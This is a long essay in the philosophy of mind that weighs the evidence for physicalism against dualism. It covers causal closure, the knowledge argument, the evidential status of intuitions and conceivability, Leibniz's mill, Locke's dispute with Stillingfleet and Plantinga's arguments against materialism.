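Meixner (2005), in *Physicalism, Dualism, and Intellectual Honesty*, argues that belief in closure is a matter of metaphysical faith. He distinguishes a strong principle, that everything with a physical effect is physical, from a weak one, that every physical thing with a cause has a physical cause. The strong principle quickly leads to physicalism, but anyone who thinks a non-physical mind moves the body already rejects that principle. The weak principle leads to physicalism only with a further premise that excludes double causation. Papineau's argument includes such a premise, so it does not beg the question in the way an argument from the strong principle does.

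Meixner also argues that physics does not need closure. Physicists look for the physical causes of physical events, and they could continue to do so even if some events turned out to have only non-physical causes. This is true, but a principle can have good evidence even if nobody's work depends on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on naturalism answers the charge of "unargued commitment" by describing how scientists changed their minds about what can have physical effects. The mechanical physics of the seventeenth century allowed very few kinds of cause, and early Newtonian physics allowed almost any. The discovery in the middle of the nineteenth century that energy is conserved narrowed the range again. According to *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism*, a short discussion of a 2001 article by Papineau, he thinks physicalism became dominant in the middle of the twentieth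 century because the evidence for closure became overwhelming only then. If he is right, physicalism did not become dominant merely because it was fashionable.

The conservation of energy does not establish closure by itself. Under this law, the total energy in a closed system stays the same, but Meixner points out that the law leaves open whether the physical world is a closed system. He adds that a mind might cause events that physicists would otherwise attribute to chance, without changing the total energy. The dualist W. D. Hart has proposed a "psychic energy" that would satisfy the law. Barbara Montero argues that the law is irrelevant to physicalism, while Koksvik, in *Conservation of Energy Is Relevant to Physicalism*, rejects her reconstruction of the argument and offers another.

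The more direct evidence comes from physiology. Melnyk argues that neurophysiologists have been so successful in explaining events in the nervous system by other events in the nervous system that we have strong evidence that other causes are never needed. The strength of this evidence depends on whether they would have noticed an exception. If minds exerted forces on neurons as large as the known ones, somebody would probably have noticed by now, so the record counts heavily against this kind of dualism. It counts only slightly against the view that minds just alter the odds of a few chance events inside a living brain, because it is much less clear that anyone would have noticed that.

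There are also doubts about how to state the causal closure principle. Some philosophers of physics think there is no causation at the most basic physical level. Tiehen, in *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism*, uses this idea to raise problems for the evidence for closure, though he does not claim to refute closure itself. Haug (2019), in *No microphysical causation? no problem*, replies that part of what physicalists mean by completeness is not about causes, and that there is strong evidence for physicalism even if basic physics contains no causation. E. J. Lowe, in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*, raises a different worry, that some forms of dualism are consistent with the strongest closure principles anyone can plausibly defend.

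Closure is therefore a less secure hypothesis than physicalists often assume, but there is evidence for it. Dualists who reject it have to explain why physiologists have found no exceptions to it.

### What the dependence of mind on brain supports

Melnyk thinks scientists have also found more general evidence for physicalism, because it made predictions that could have turned out false. If physicalism is true, whatever controls our behaviour must be a physical object complicated enough to do so. Anatomists could have found only fluid in the skull, but they found the brain. Physicalism also implies that people cannot do anything that a purely physical thing could not do, and researchers have repeatedly failed to demonstrate certain kinds of telepathy and psychokinesis. Finally, physicalism predicts that purely physical systems can behave in elaborate and unpredictable ways. Melnyk says that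 if engineers had never built anything more capable than a 1950s washing machine, this would have been important evidence against physicalism.

These findings mostly concern behaviour. They are evidence against the view that a separate mind has to do our reasoning, but much weaker evidence against property dualism, because property dualists also expect the brain to be complicated and can accept that it produces all our behaviour.

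The same is true of the evidence that the mind depends on the brain. Melnyk argues that each kind of mental state, including doing mental arithmetic or thinking that God exists, requires some distinctive activity in the person's brain. Lycan is more sceptical about correlations, and doubts that all the people who believe that a Frenchman has been assassinated in Trafalgar Square share any neural feature. But Melnyk's claim does not require a shared feature, since the distinctive activity could differ from person to person.

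Suppose that, before anyone had studied the brain, physicalism had a probability of 50 per cent and two kinds of dualism had 25 per cent each. On the first kind, every mental state needs its own brain activity, and on the second, most thinking needs none. Scientists then discover that every mental state does need its own brain activity. This rules out the second kind of dualism, so the probability of physicalism rises to about 67 per cent and that of the first kind of dualism to about 33 per cent. Physicalism and dualism as a whole were equally probable before the discovery, and physicalism is now twice as probable. But physicalism was already twice as probable as the first kind of dualism, and the discovery has not changed that.

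Melnyk accepts that both physicalism and dualism can predict the mind's dependence on the brain, but prefers physicalism because it does so without extra laws or extra kinds of state. To predict this dependence, dualists have to choose a version of their view that is less simple than physicalism. The argument then relies on simplicity to favor physicalism.

Lycan thinks that even a substance dualist can explain the mind's dependence on the brain. The signals that reach the eye contain much less information than the resulting visual experience, so perhaps the mind needs the brain to process them. It may also need the brain to reason, just as most people need a calculator for difficult sums. Lycan admits that physicalism explains the brain's importance better, and that his own explanation is plausible only to someone who is already a dualist.

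### Two arguments that the sides are level

Lycan's paper is unusual because he argues against his own side. He considers nine standard objections to substance dualism and concludes that a dualist can answer them fairly respectably. He thinks the most serious is that we have no good model of how a non-physical mind could move a body. But we have no agreed theory of causation either, and Descartes made the problem worse than it needs to be by saying that minds are not in space. Lycan suggests that the dualist should instead place the mind where it seems to be, in the head behind the eyes. This would also help explain why each mind affects one particular body.

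He concludes that the arguments for dualism and for materialism both fail, and that materialism is "not significantly better supported than dualism". He remains a materialist, and says that he does not proportion his belief to the evidence. He also admits to a double standard. He had always felt entitled to dismiss dualism until somebody gave him a valid deductive argument with premises he *had* to accept.

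Lycan shows that nobody has an argument of that kind for physicalism. But he seems to hold physicalism to much the same standard, because his usual complaint about an argument for it is that a committed dualist could reject one of the premises. An argument can make a view more probable without forcing its opponents to agree. And if the arguments do leave a tie, that is when Lycan thinks simplicity should count, and it favours physicalism. He could reply, correctly, that philosophers still disagree about whether physicalism fits all the facts, but he himself thinks that it does.

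Meixner, a substance dualist, says that dualism is at least as rational as physicalism. In one place he goes further and puts the burden of proof on physicalists. He imagines seeing a stick that looks bent in water but feels straight. Even if this experience had exactly the same causes and effects as some event in his brain, he says, the two would still appear to be different things. Because they appear different, he argues, physicalists have to show that they are identical, not just that he might be mistaken.

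The appearance that experiences are not physical is evidence for dualism only if we would expect it more if dualism were true than if it were false. Smart's paper gives a reason to doubt that we would. Lightning is an electrical discharge, but people can see lightning all their lives without suspecting this. If an experience were a brain process, there is no obvious reason we could tell by having it. So Meixner needs to explain why this appearance is more trustworthy than the appearance that lightning has nothing to do with electricity.

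### Illusionism as the default theory

Daniel Dennett argued in 2016 that illusionism should be the default theory of consciousness. Illusionists think that experience only seems to have special felt qualities, and that the brain somehow creates this false impression. Dennett compared this with stage magic. When a magician seems to saw someone in half, sensible people look for the trick before they consider real magic. He thought that researchers should likewise develop illusionism in detail, and give it up only if it clearly fails.

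This may be good advice about what to investigate first, but it gives little reason to believe illusionism. We expect a trick in the theatre because people have explained many tricks before. Nobody has yet explained in comparable detail how a brain could create the illusion of pain in someone who feels none. Critics would add that if it seems to you that you are in pain, you are in pain. Kripke relied on this feature of pain. The doctors who treated the acid theory of ulcers as their default also meant to give it up if it clearly failed, but they took years to notice that it had failed.

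### Mary and the double standard

Deviatko (2025), in *Mind-Body Dualism and Asymmetry of Standards of Evidence*, argues that philosophers ask more of dualist arguments than of physicalist ones. His test case is the knowledge argument, which Frank Jackson published in 1982. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour vision, including how surfaces reflect light and how the eye and brain respond to each wavelength. One day she leaves the room and sees something red. It seems that she learns something new, which is what it is like to see red. Deviatko sets out the argument as follows:

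1. Before she leaves, Mary knows every physical fact about human colour vision.
2. Before she leaves, there are some facts about human colour vision that she does not know.
3. So there are non-physical facts about human colour vision.

The first premise is part of the story, so physicalists usually question the second premise or what follows from it. Melnyk describes the most influential reply, which is that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. He imagines that he has lost his memory and reads in a newspaper that somebody called Andrew Melnyk will be flogged tomorrow. Later he discovers that he is Andrew Melnyk. He has learned something important, but the flogging is the event he had already read about. Perhaps Mary likewise already knew, under a scientific description, about the property she now experiences. A dualist can ask why, in that case, she could not work out what seeing red would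 be like. Gertler argues on the dualist's behalf that physical facts normally allow us to deduce whatever they necessitate, at least in principle. For example, the facts about H₂O molecules allow us to deduce the shape of water in a glass.

Dennett instead denied that Mary would learn anything. In his version of the story, somebody tests her by giving her a blue banana, and she realises at once that it is the wrong colour. He thought that if she knew every physical fact about colour vision, she would know in advance what each colour would be like. Deviatko objects that this relies on a materialist intuition that physical knowledge is complete, even though physicalists tell dualists not to trust intuitions about Mary.

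Whether this is a double standard depends on what Dennett was trying to show. If he was claiming that Mary would recognise the colour, he needed to support that claim, and his story supports it no better than Jackson's story supports the opposite. But a critic can claim only that we cannot tell what Mary would know, because none of us can imagine knowing every physical fact. Derk Pereboom similarly claims only that the facts about experience might be deducible from the physical facts. It is reasonable to ask less of Pereboom than of Jackson, because Jackson was trying to prove that physicalism is false, while Pereboom is only trying to show that Jackson did not succeed. By the same rule, a dualist responding to the physicalist's causal argument can say that Papineau has not established closure without having to prove that closure is false.

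Gertler adds that if we know too little about future science to say what Mary could deduce, we also know too little to be confident that physical science will one day explain everything.

Jackson himself later gave up his argument. Howard Robinson has reconstructed his reasons, and Deviatko reports them in these steps:

1. If the knowledge argument is sound and closure is true, then the felt qualities of experience have no physical effects.
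2. They do have physical effects.
3. So either the knowledge argument is unsound or closure is false.
4. The success of science obliges us to believe in closure.
5. So the knowledge argument is unsound.

Robinson complains that this does not explain what is wrong with the knowledge argument. Deviatko complains that Jackson assumes closure without argument, although dualists have to argue for everything they say.

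Robinson's complaint is fair but not decisive. If somebody shows you a proof that 1 equals 2, you know that it contains a mistake before you have found it. Whether Jackson was in a similar position depends on how confident he could be about closure. Steps 1 to 3 show only that we cannot accept the knowledge argument, closure and the physical effects of experience all at once, so a dualist who is sure about Mary can use them to reject closure. Everything therefore depends on step 4. Physicalists answer that closure has independent support, because the evidence for it comes from several centuries of physics and physiology and was not gathered to answer Jackson. Deviatko allows that closure may have such support, but he wants physicalists to recognise that it needs defending.

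Deviatko also thinks that unequal standards can be justified. He accepts that dualism adds more to our picture of the world and even applies Sagan's maxim to it, but he thinks the knowledge argument provides the extraordinary evidence required. That seems too generous, since the argument relies on our judgement about what Mary would learn, which physicalists dispute. He defends unequal standards more generally by saying that they vary with the possible harms and risks in a given context. But as Aijaz and colleagues argue, the harm a mistake would do does not justify an uneven standard when we only want to know the truth. If dualists need better arguments than physicalists do, it must be because the evidence so far favours physicalism.

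Physicalism has some advantage in probability over dualism, but this doesn't entitle physicalists to have their view accepted until somebody refutes it. The advantage is large over dualists who think that the mind works independently of the brain. It is much smaller over property dualists who accept that laws of nature connect every experience to the brain, because they expect most of the same evidence, and the case against them depends largely on how much weight simplicity deserves. It may still be efficient to ask a dualist to argue first, since most philosophers already know the case for physicalism. But once she has presented the Mary thought experiment, a physicalist who replies only that she has the burden of proof has not answered her argument.

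## Whether an intuition counts as evidence

It seems to many people that Mary learns something when she first sees red, and that C-fibres could fire without pain. Philosophers call such appearances intuitions, but they disagree about what an intuition is, and some doubt that having one is any reason to believe something about the world outside your own mind.

### Three accounts of intuition

George Bealer holds that an intuition is a conscious episode in which something seems true. For example, one of de Morgan's laws is that if "A or B" is false, then A and B are both false. When you first read this law, it may seem neither true nor false, but after a moment it seems true.

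The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) gives the main reason for distinguishing such a seeming from a belief: something can seem true to people who know it is false. For example, it seems that for every property there is a set containing exactly the things that have it. Bertrand Russell showed that this principle leads to a contradiction, because it implies that there is a set of all sets that are not members of themselves, and that set would be a member of itself if and only if it was not. Logicians therefore reject the principle, but it can still seem true to them, just as the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them.

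Other philosophers think intuitions are more ordinary states, such as opinions or inclinations. David Lewis called them "simply opinions", and Peter van Inwagen suggests that some of them are tendencies that make a belief attractive. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux (2009), in *If Intuitions Must Be Evidential then Philosophy is in Big Trouble*, argue that intuitions are a kind of inclination to believe. They explain Russell's case by saying that inclinations can conflict. Just as you can be inclined both to eat a cake and to keep to your diet, a logician can be inclined to accept the principle about sets but more strongly inclined to reject it. If they are right, "I believe it because I find it intuitive" means roughly "I believe it because I am inclined to", which gives a cause of the belief but no support for it.

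Kirk Ludwig defends a third account, on which an intuition is a judgement that you make solely because you are competent with the concepts involved. Anyone who has the concepts of a square and of the number five can judge that no square has five sides. But such competence may guarantee that the judgement is true, in which case a false judgement is never an intuition. A dualist and a physicalist would then have to settle whether C-fibres could fire without pain before they could agree whether the dualist had an intuition about it. Bealer's account avoids this problem, because both can accept that the claim seems true to the dualist.

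### The fact that it seems so, and the fact itself

Suppose you know that if Celtic won today, they are champions, and a trusted friend tells you that they won. Weatherson (2009), in *Evidence Neutrality*, uses this example to distinguish two things that could be your evidence: that Celtic won, and that your friend said so. Only the first entails that Celtic are champions, but you can be more certain of the second, since your friend might be wrong. Similarly, a dualist's evidence might be that C-fibres could fire without pain, or the psychological fact that this seems true to her.

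Williamson (2004), in *Philosophical 'Intuitions' and Scepticism about Judgement*, thinks philosophers make a serious mistake when they offer as evidence only the psychological fact that something seems true to them. They do this because their opponents cannot easily deny that fact. But they then have to argue from a fact about people to a fact about pain, knowledge or causes, and it is hard to see how. Philosophers who said that our eyes only give us evidence about our own experiences had the same difficulty showing that there are tables. Williamson thinks the retreat to psychological facts depends on an impossible ideal, that we should always be able to tell without controversy what our evidence is. In his view, what people call intuitions are just ordinary judgements, and our evidence is whatever we know. *Williamson on Intuitions* (2011), a blog post, quotes his remark that the fact that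 someone judges something to be so is "not even a prima facie reason for doubting it".

This protects the dualist from the bad objection that her premise is "only an intuition", but it does not help her much otherwise. If her evidence is what she knows, and C-fibres could not fire without pain, she never had the evidence she thought she had. She and the physicalist still have to argue about whether the premise is true. Williamson has more recently compared philosophers' judgements about cases to scientific data, which can contain errors that researchers need to remove. In a review that Leiter (2025) recommended in *Williamson "the bullet-biter"*, Daniel Greco sees a tension between this comparison and Williamson's earlier view. There does seem to be one, since data can be false but nobody can know something false.

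A middle position is that having an intuition justifies you in using its content as a premise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, few philosophical arguments have premises about anyone's psychology, but we can still ask what justifies their premises. Cath (2012) argues in *Evidence and Intuition* that intuitions can be crucial evidence without leading to the scepticism that Williamson fears. For example, an accurate intuition might be a way of coming to know something, as seeing is.

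The difference between the two kinds of evidence matters for a short argument about zombies:

1. Many people find zombies conceivable.
2. So zombies are conceivable.
3. So physicalism is false.

This leaves out a step between 2 and 3, from "conceivable" to "possible". The argument depends mostly on that step, which the largest group in the PhilPapers survey rejected.

How much weight the zombie intuition carries depends on what "conceivable" means. If it means that people can imagine zombies without noticing a contradiction, then our failure to find one easily shows that zombies are conceivable. But people could also imagine, without noticing a contradiction, that every property has its set, which is impossible. If "conceivable" means that a perfect reasoner could not rule zombies out, then the step from conceivable to possible is more plausible, but it is less clear that our own failure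 to find a contradiction shows that zombies are conceivable. A dualist needs to use the word in the same sense throughout.

### The case for trusting what seems true

The best-known defence of intuitions is the principle that Huemer (2007), in *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism*, calls phenomenal conservatism. He holds that if something seems true to you, you have at least some justification for believing it, unless you have a defeater, which is a reason for doubt. The principle applies to appearances of every kind, including what you see and remember, what you notice about your own mind, and what seems true when you think about it.

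The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*, which Huemer also wrote, describes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that what seems true is false. If a stick in water looks bent but feels straight, how it feels is a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the appearance is not a reliable guide to what is true. If you learn that a red light is shining on a wall that looks red, the wall may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a good reason to think it is. Good evidence that pain is a brain process would be a rebutting defeater for the intuition that C-fibres could fire without pain. Evidence that people would have this intuition whether or not it was true would be an undercutting defeater.

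Huemer's main argument is that nobody can consistently reject appearances as a source of justification:

1. All the beliefs that might be justified are ultimately based on how things seem.
2. A belief is justified only if what it is based on is a source of justification.
3. So if appearances are not a source of justification, no belief is justified, including the belief that they are not.

Laurence BonJour replies that a critic can accept some appearances and reject others. Huemer thinks that the critic then has the burden of identifying a relevant difference between them. This is reasonable, but the critic may be able to find one. Someone who trusts her eyes and her judgements about logic, but not her judgements about remote possibilities, does not undermine her own position. She only has to explain what is wrong with the judgements she rejects.

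The same is true of a similar charge against people who reject intuitions in particular. They usually rely on some principle about evidence, such as that we should believe only what helps to explain our experiences. Joel Pust asks what could support such a principle except its seeming true. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux answer, following Hume, that a sceptic can use an opponent's method to refute it. If our intuitions about evidence count against relying on intuition, that is a problem for people who trust intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply leaves the sceptic without any justified view of what evidence is. But even if Pust is right, he has shown only that we need some intuitions. We could keep the ones about evidence and still distrust those about zombies.

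Critics of phenomenal conservatism also say that it counts too many beliefs as justified. Peter Markie imagines someone looking at a walnut tree that, because of a brain malfunction, seems to him to have been planted on April 24, 1914. Huemer accepts that such a person could have some justification for believing this, but adds that any normal adult would have a defeater, since people cannot tell by looking at a tree when it was planted.

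Susanna Siegel's example is more relevant to the debate about the mind. Jill believes, for no good reason, that Jack is angry, and her belief makes his face look angry to her. If she doesn't know that her belief has this effect, phenomenal conservatism implies that the look of his face gives her some justification for that same belief. Philosophers who have defended a view of the mind for decades may be in a similar position. Zombies may seem possible to a dualist, or impossible to a physicalist, partly because of what each already believes. Anyone who suspects this about their own intuition has an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to doubt that the intuition supports their view.

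### Calibration, practice and persuasion

Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on Reflective Equilibrium*, argued that we should dismiss philosophical intuition as "epistemologically valueless" because we cannot test it independently, as we can test one thermometer against another. The argument depends on the premise that a source of evidence justifies beliefs only if we have independent reason to think it reliable. If that premise applies to every source of evidence, it leads to a regress, because whatever we used to test intuition would need a test of its own. Nor can anyone show that perception and memory in general are reliable without relying on one or the other.

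So we can't expect a complete independent test, but we can check particular perceptions by touching what we see, asking other people to look, and finding out whether our predictions come true. We can occasionally check an intuition in a similar way. It once seemed obvious that exactly one parallel to a given line must pass through any point not on that line. Physicists now think that physical space is curved and lacks this property, so at least one strong intuition about what must be the case was wrong.

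We could not check by observation the intuition that zombies are possible, because a zombie would look and behave exactly like a conscious person. Hanrahan (2008), in *The Problem With Zombies*, adds that only the person who has an intuition has access to it. If David Chalmers intuits that a zombie world is possible and she intuits that it is not, they cannot find out which of them is wrong. She concludes that intuitions cannot justify any claim about what is possible. Her conclusion is too strong if a belief can be justified without being checked, but an intuition that nobody can check deserves less confidence than one that has passed some tests.

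In *Philosophy without Intuitions* (2012), Cappelen rejects an assumption that most people on both sides share, that philosophers characteristically rely on intuitions as evidence. He thinks a close reading of their famous thought experiments turns up arguments instead. Boghossian's *Philosophy without Intuitions?* stresses that this claim is only about what philosophers do. Cappelen does not deny that intuitions exist or say that philosophers would be wrong to rely on them.

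It is doubtful whether Cappelen's claim that philosophers do not use intuitions as evidence is true of the philosophy of mind. Ned Block imagined the people of China organising themselves so that, together, they did everything that the parts of a brain do. It seems that this system would feel nothing, which is a problem for functionalists, who think that having a mind is just a matter of being organised in the right way. Functionalists usually do not deny that it seems so, but try to explain the appearance away or revise their theory to fit it, which suggests that they give it some weight. Andow (2021) argues more generally that parts of philosophical practice are hard to explain if philosophers do not use intuitions as evidence. Even if Cappelen is right about what philosophers do, the zombie argument still needs some reason to believe that zombies are possible, and many people can offer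 only that they seem possible.

Earlenbaugh and Molyneux agree that philosophers appeal to intuitions, but think these appeals work by persuasion. They imagine a philosopher, Harry, who is strongly inclined to believe four propositions and cannot say why. Nearly all his colleagues share these inclinations, so they use the propositions as premises and reject theories that conflict with them, and Harry builds a career on papers of this kind. This depends on the inclinations being shared, and would happen whether or not the propositions were true.

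Skeptics about intuition also have a reason to think that intuitions are not evidence about many of the things philosophers study. Events in the world cause our perceptions, but a merely possible world cannot cause anything in ours, so it is hard to see how an intuition could be sensitive to what happens there. A defender might reply that the same objection would apply to arithmetic, since numbers don't cause anything either, and we do know that 2 + 2 = 4. But in arithmetic we can prove results from a few simple principles, and people who do the sums carefully nearly always agree, whereas we have no such proofs or agreement about whether zombies are possible.

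If an intuition can serve only as a shared starting point, the zombie intuition does not qualify as one, because most respondents to the PhilPapers survey did not accept that zombies are possible.

### Whether intuitions about possibility are worse than others

Even someone who trusts intuitions in general might distrust those about what could have been the case. We can learn about some possibilities through perception, since whatever is actual is possible, but we can't perceive the ones that never happened. Stephen Yablo argued in 1993 that we can learn about these by conceiving them. On his account, you find something conceivable if you can imagine a world that you take to make it true, which requires more than being unable to rule it out. If you don't know whether some hundred-digit number is prime, you can imagine a mathematician announcing that it is, but the number might still not be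 prime in the world you imagined.

For Yablo, conceiving something is evidence that it is possible, but you lose this evidence if you have reason to think that some truth makes the thing impossible, and that you found it conceivable only because you overlooked this truth or what follows from it. People who thought that gold might have had atomic number 78 did not know that its atomic number is 79. In the case of C-fibres, the overlooked truth would be that pain *is* the firing of C-fibres. To defeat the dualist's evidence, a physicalist needs some reason to believe this hypothesis, such as its being the simplest explanation of why pains and brain states go together, and cannot just mention it. How strongly the dualist's intuition supports dualism therefore depends partly on how good the other evidence for physicalism is.

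Van Inwagen uses Yablo's account to reach a more sceptical conclusion. His example is transparent iron. To imagine a world that contains it, you would have to imagine how iron atoms could be arranged so that light passed through, and few people know enough to try. Picturing a physicist who holds up a clear lump of metal and accepts a Nobel Prize for making it is not enough, because the lump you picture need not be iron. As the *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) explains, he accepts that we know many everyday possibilities and even some that matter in philosophy, but denies that we can know, or even reasonably believe, that there could be disembodied souls. He compares us to people in prescientific times who judged distances well on the ground and assumed that they could judge the distance of the sun and moon in the same way.

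Zombies seem remote enough for this to apply. Nobody imagines a zombie by picturing billions of neurons and checking that no experience results. A dualist may reply that the details matter for iron but not here, because no further fact about how neurons are arranged could make it clearer why they should feel like something. But that reply relies on another claim about what is impossible, which is just as remote from everyday life.

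According to *Van Inwagen's Nod to John Seddon* (2021), a common objection to van Inwagen is that he gives no good reason for a presumption against remote possibilities. The paper traces much of his scepticism to a 1972 paper by Seddon, which his critics often overlook. Another objection is that his doubts may also apply to ordinary possibilities. If conceiving something is no guide to whether it is possible, how do you know that you could have got up later today? If it is a guide in that case, van Inwagen has to say where it stops being one. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* defends conceivability partly by arguing that a single account of how we know what is possible is better than several, and that scepticism about conceivability would threaten an established way of doing philosophy.

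The first part of this reply is right to reject wholesale doubt, since any argument that would stop you from knowing that you could have got up later has probably gone wrong somewhere. But van Inwagen can explain why everyday cases are different. You have got up later on other days, and so have people much like you. Hanrahan knows that her computer could crash because she can imagine her cat jumping on the keyboard, but she also knows that other computers have crashed. We have no such examples to support the possibility of zombies. Philosophers have long relied on conceivability, but that does not show that it works for remote cases. So it seems reasonable to give intuitions about zombies some weight, but less than everyday judgements about what could have happened.

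Van Inwagen's scepticism about judgements of remote cases also applies to some physicalists. Someone who rejects zombies simply because they seem impossible is making such a judgement, as is a dualist such as Alvin Plantinga, who finds it impossible for a physical thing to think. The scepticism is less of a threat to physicalists who argue that their view best explains the evidence.

### What an intuition does for the burden of proof

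Suppose that, after careful thought, it seems to a dualist that C-fibres could fire without pain. If phenomenal conservatism is right, this gives her some reason to believe it, without her first having to prove that her intuitions are reliable. This may meet her attitudinal burden, the requirement to have enough evidence for her belief, but only if the seeming is strong enough and she has no defeater that outweighs it.

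One possible defeater is that other careful people disagree. Richard Feldman describes two people with equally good eyesight who look at the same scene, but only one of them seems to see something. He thinks that once they have compared notes and know each other to be honest, both should suspend judgement. The dualist could say that someone who lacks her intuition may not yet have understood the case. This is sometimes true of students, but it is hard to believe of philosophers who have written about the subject for decades. So she should probably be less confident than she would be if everyone agreed with her, even if she need not give up her belief.

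The dualist also has a dialectical burden if she wants to convince a physicalist who does not share her intuition. If she tells him that painless C-fibre firing seems possible to her, he can believe her, but he learns only that she has the intuition. How much this should move him depends on how much more likely people are to have the intuition if it is true than if it is false. Suppose he thinks 60 per cent of careful people would have it if C-fibres could fire without pain, and 50 per cent would have it even if they could not. Her report then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, so if he began with even odds, he should now think it about 55 per cent likely that she is right. Ten more dualists with the same training would not add ten times as much evidence, because their intuitions may all have the same source.

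A dualist who fails to convince a physicalist may still have evidence for her view. Weatherson distinguishes good evidence from evidence that an opponent will accept, and quotes Lewis's refusal to argue with philosophers who think that some contradictions are true. Lewis kept his view while admitting that he could not defend it against them without assuming what they denied. Unlike the dualist, though, Lewis could rely on a principle that almost everyone accepts. To convince the physicalist, the dualist needs an argument from premises he already accepts. He, in turn, needs to give her a reason to think that the case she describes is impossible, or that it would have seemed possible to her even if it were not, if he wants to change her mind.

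## The intuition that a physical thing cannot think

The intuition that C-fibres could fire without pain is about what is possible. Some dualists rely instead on the intuition that no physical thing could think, however complicated. This claim is much stronger than the claim that nobody has yet explained how brains think. It is hard to tell whether someone with this intuition has recognised an impossibility or merely cannot see how a physical thing could think.

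### Leibniz's mill

In section 17 of the *Monadology* (1714), Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. If we walked around inside it, he said, we would find nothing to explain a perception, by which he meant roughly what we now call a thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind*, he held that nobody could explain perception mechanically and that it therefore could not be a physical process.

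A physicalist might say that we find nothing only because the important parts are too small to see. Leibniz had answered this in a 1702 letter to Pierre Bayle. He wrote that even eyes that could see the smallest parts of bodies would not help, because a more refined machine differs from a mill only in degree.

But finding nothing in the machine that explains thought does not show that the machine does not think. Scholars disagree about how Leibniz meant to fill this gap, and Lodge (2014) surveys three earlier interpretations before proposing a fourth. Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, finds two arguments in Leibniz's writings from 1702 to 1704. One relies on Leibniz's definition of perception as the representation of many things in something simple, meaning something without parts. A mirror may represent a room accurately, but it has parts, so by this definition it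 does not perceive the room. The same is true of a brain. This explains why Leibniz rejected physicalism, but a physicalist has no reason to accept the definition.

The other argument comes from the *New Essays*, which Leibniz wrote in reply to John Locke:

1. It is inconceivable that sizes, shapes and motions should combine to produce thought.
2. Some creature could understand anything that happens naturally, without a miracle.
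3. So matter does not naturally think.

Leibniz supported the second premise by saying that God would not create a world with inexplicable connections. He accepted that we must not deny something just because *we* cannot understand it. So the first premise has to mean that no creature could understand how matter thinks, and it is hard to see how Leibniz could know that. As Duncan points out, we may lack some insight, or our minds may be too limited.

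### Locke and Stillingfleet

Locke had warned against this kind of reasoning. In the *Essay concerning Human Understanding* (1689), he wrote that we may never know whether God has given suitably arranged matter "a power to perceive and think", or has joined an immaterial thinking substance to it. Duncan (2023), in *Locke and His Critics on the Possibility of Material Minds*, contrasts this with the earlier views of Hobbes, who thought talk of immaterial substances was meaningless, and Descartes, who thought nothing extended in space could think. Locke thought the ideas of thinking matter and of an immaterial mind both made sense. He thought our minds were very probably immaterial, but denied that anyone could demonstrate it.

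Locke called God's gift of thought to matter "superaddition", and his interpreters disagree about what it would involve. On one reading, God would rearrange the small parts of a body and thought would result from the new arrangement, which would be close to physicalism. On another, thought would depend directly on God's will and not on the nature of the body, which would be closer to property dualism. Either way, Locke claimed only that we cannot rule out a thinking material thing, not that physicalism is true.

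Edward Stillingfleet, the Bishop of Worcester, attacked Locke's view in 1697. Each man published three contributions to the dispute, and they argued partly about who had to prove what. Stillingfleet complained that, on Locke's principles, nobody could use the fact that we think to prove that we have an immaterial soul. In his replies, collected in *Works of John Locke, vol. 3*, Locke admitted this but pointed out that Stillingfleet had not proved that we have one either. Locke said he would gladly become the bishop's convert if the bishop ever produced a proof.

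Stillingfleet argued that matter has certain essential properties, and that not even God could make it think while it kept them. Locke replied that adding a property to something need not remove the ones it already has. The matter in a peach tree grows and the matter in an elephant moves itself, which matter in general does not do, but both are still matter. To show that matter could not think, Stillingfleet would have to find a contradiction in the idea, as there is in something being both solid and not solid at the same time. He had shown only that we cannot conceive *how* matter thinks, which Locke had already granted.

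This is a good reply to Stillingfleet, who claimed to know that thinking matter is impossible. But Locke sometimes went further and said that if Stillingfleet denied that God could make matter think, without having proved it impossible, he was denying that God could do something possible. This is an argument from ignorance, because Locke was entitled to say only that thinking matter had not been ruled out, not that it was possible.

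### Plantinga's two arguments

In *Against Materialism* (2006), Plantinga gives two arguments that people are not material objects. In the first, he imagines God replacing every cell in your body within a microsecond and destroying the originals, while you go on reading the comics. A new cell takes a little time to become part of a body, because it must first start exchanging signals and nourishment with the cells around it. If the replacement is faster than this, your old body no longer exists. But it seems possible that you still do. If so, you could exist when your body does not. Your body could not, so you are not your body. Plantinga argues in the same way that you are not your brain.

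A physicalist can accept that somebody might be reading the comics after the replacement, but doubt that it would be you. A newly made duplicate would also remember the beginning of the comic strip and feel as if nothing had happened. Plantinga admits that people who like this argument might be confusing two things: seeing that the replacement is possible, and failing to see that it is impossible. For readers who distrust intuitions of possibility, he therefore offers a second argument, which starts from an impossibility. We can set it out like this:

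1. People have beliefs.
2. Every belief has a content, which is the proposition that the person believes.
3. If physicalism is true, a belief is an event or structure in someone's nervous system.
4. No event or structure in a nervous system could have a content.
5. So physicalism is false.

Someone might believe that Marcel Proust is a subtler writer than Louis L'Amour, who wrote westerns. The content of this belief makes it true or false, and makes it about Proust rather than Cleveland. Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for the fact that thoughts are about things. According to physicalists, the belief also involves a certain number of neurons, connected in certain ways and firing at certain rates.

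A physicalist might object that there are no beliefs, only people who believe in various ways. Plantinga replies that someone would presumably believe in the all-men-are-mortal way only if something in her brain had the content that all men are mortal. So the argument depends mostly on premise 4.

Physical things do seem to have some kind of content. Smoke means fire, a column of mercury shows the temperature, and a certain pattern of firing in a frog's brain shows that a fly is passing. Plantinga accepts this, but says these things are only indicators, reliably correlated with something else, usually because one causes the other. Indicating something is different from believing it. When your blood contains too little salt, something in your body registers it, but neither that part of your body nor your blood *believes* that you are short of salt.

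Sentences have content too, and so do the magnetic patterns that store them on a computer disk. But Plantinga says their content is derived, because they express propositions only when people who already have thoughts use them to do so. Nobody uses your neurons this way. If a pattern of neural firing is your belief about Proust, it must have its content without getting it from another thinker.

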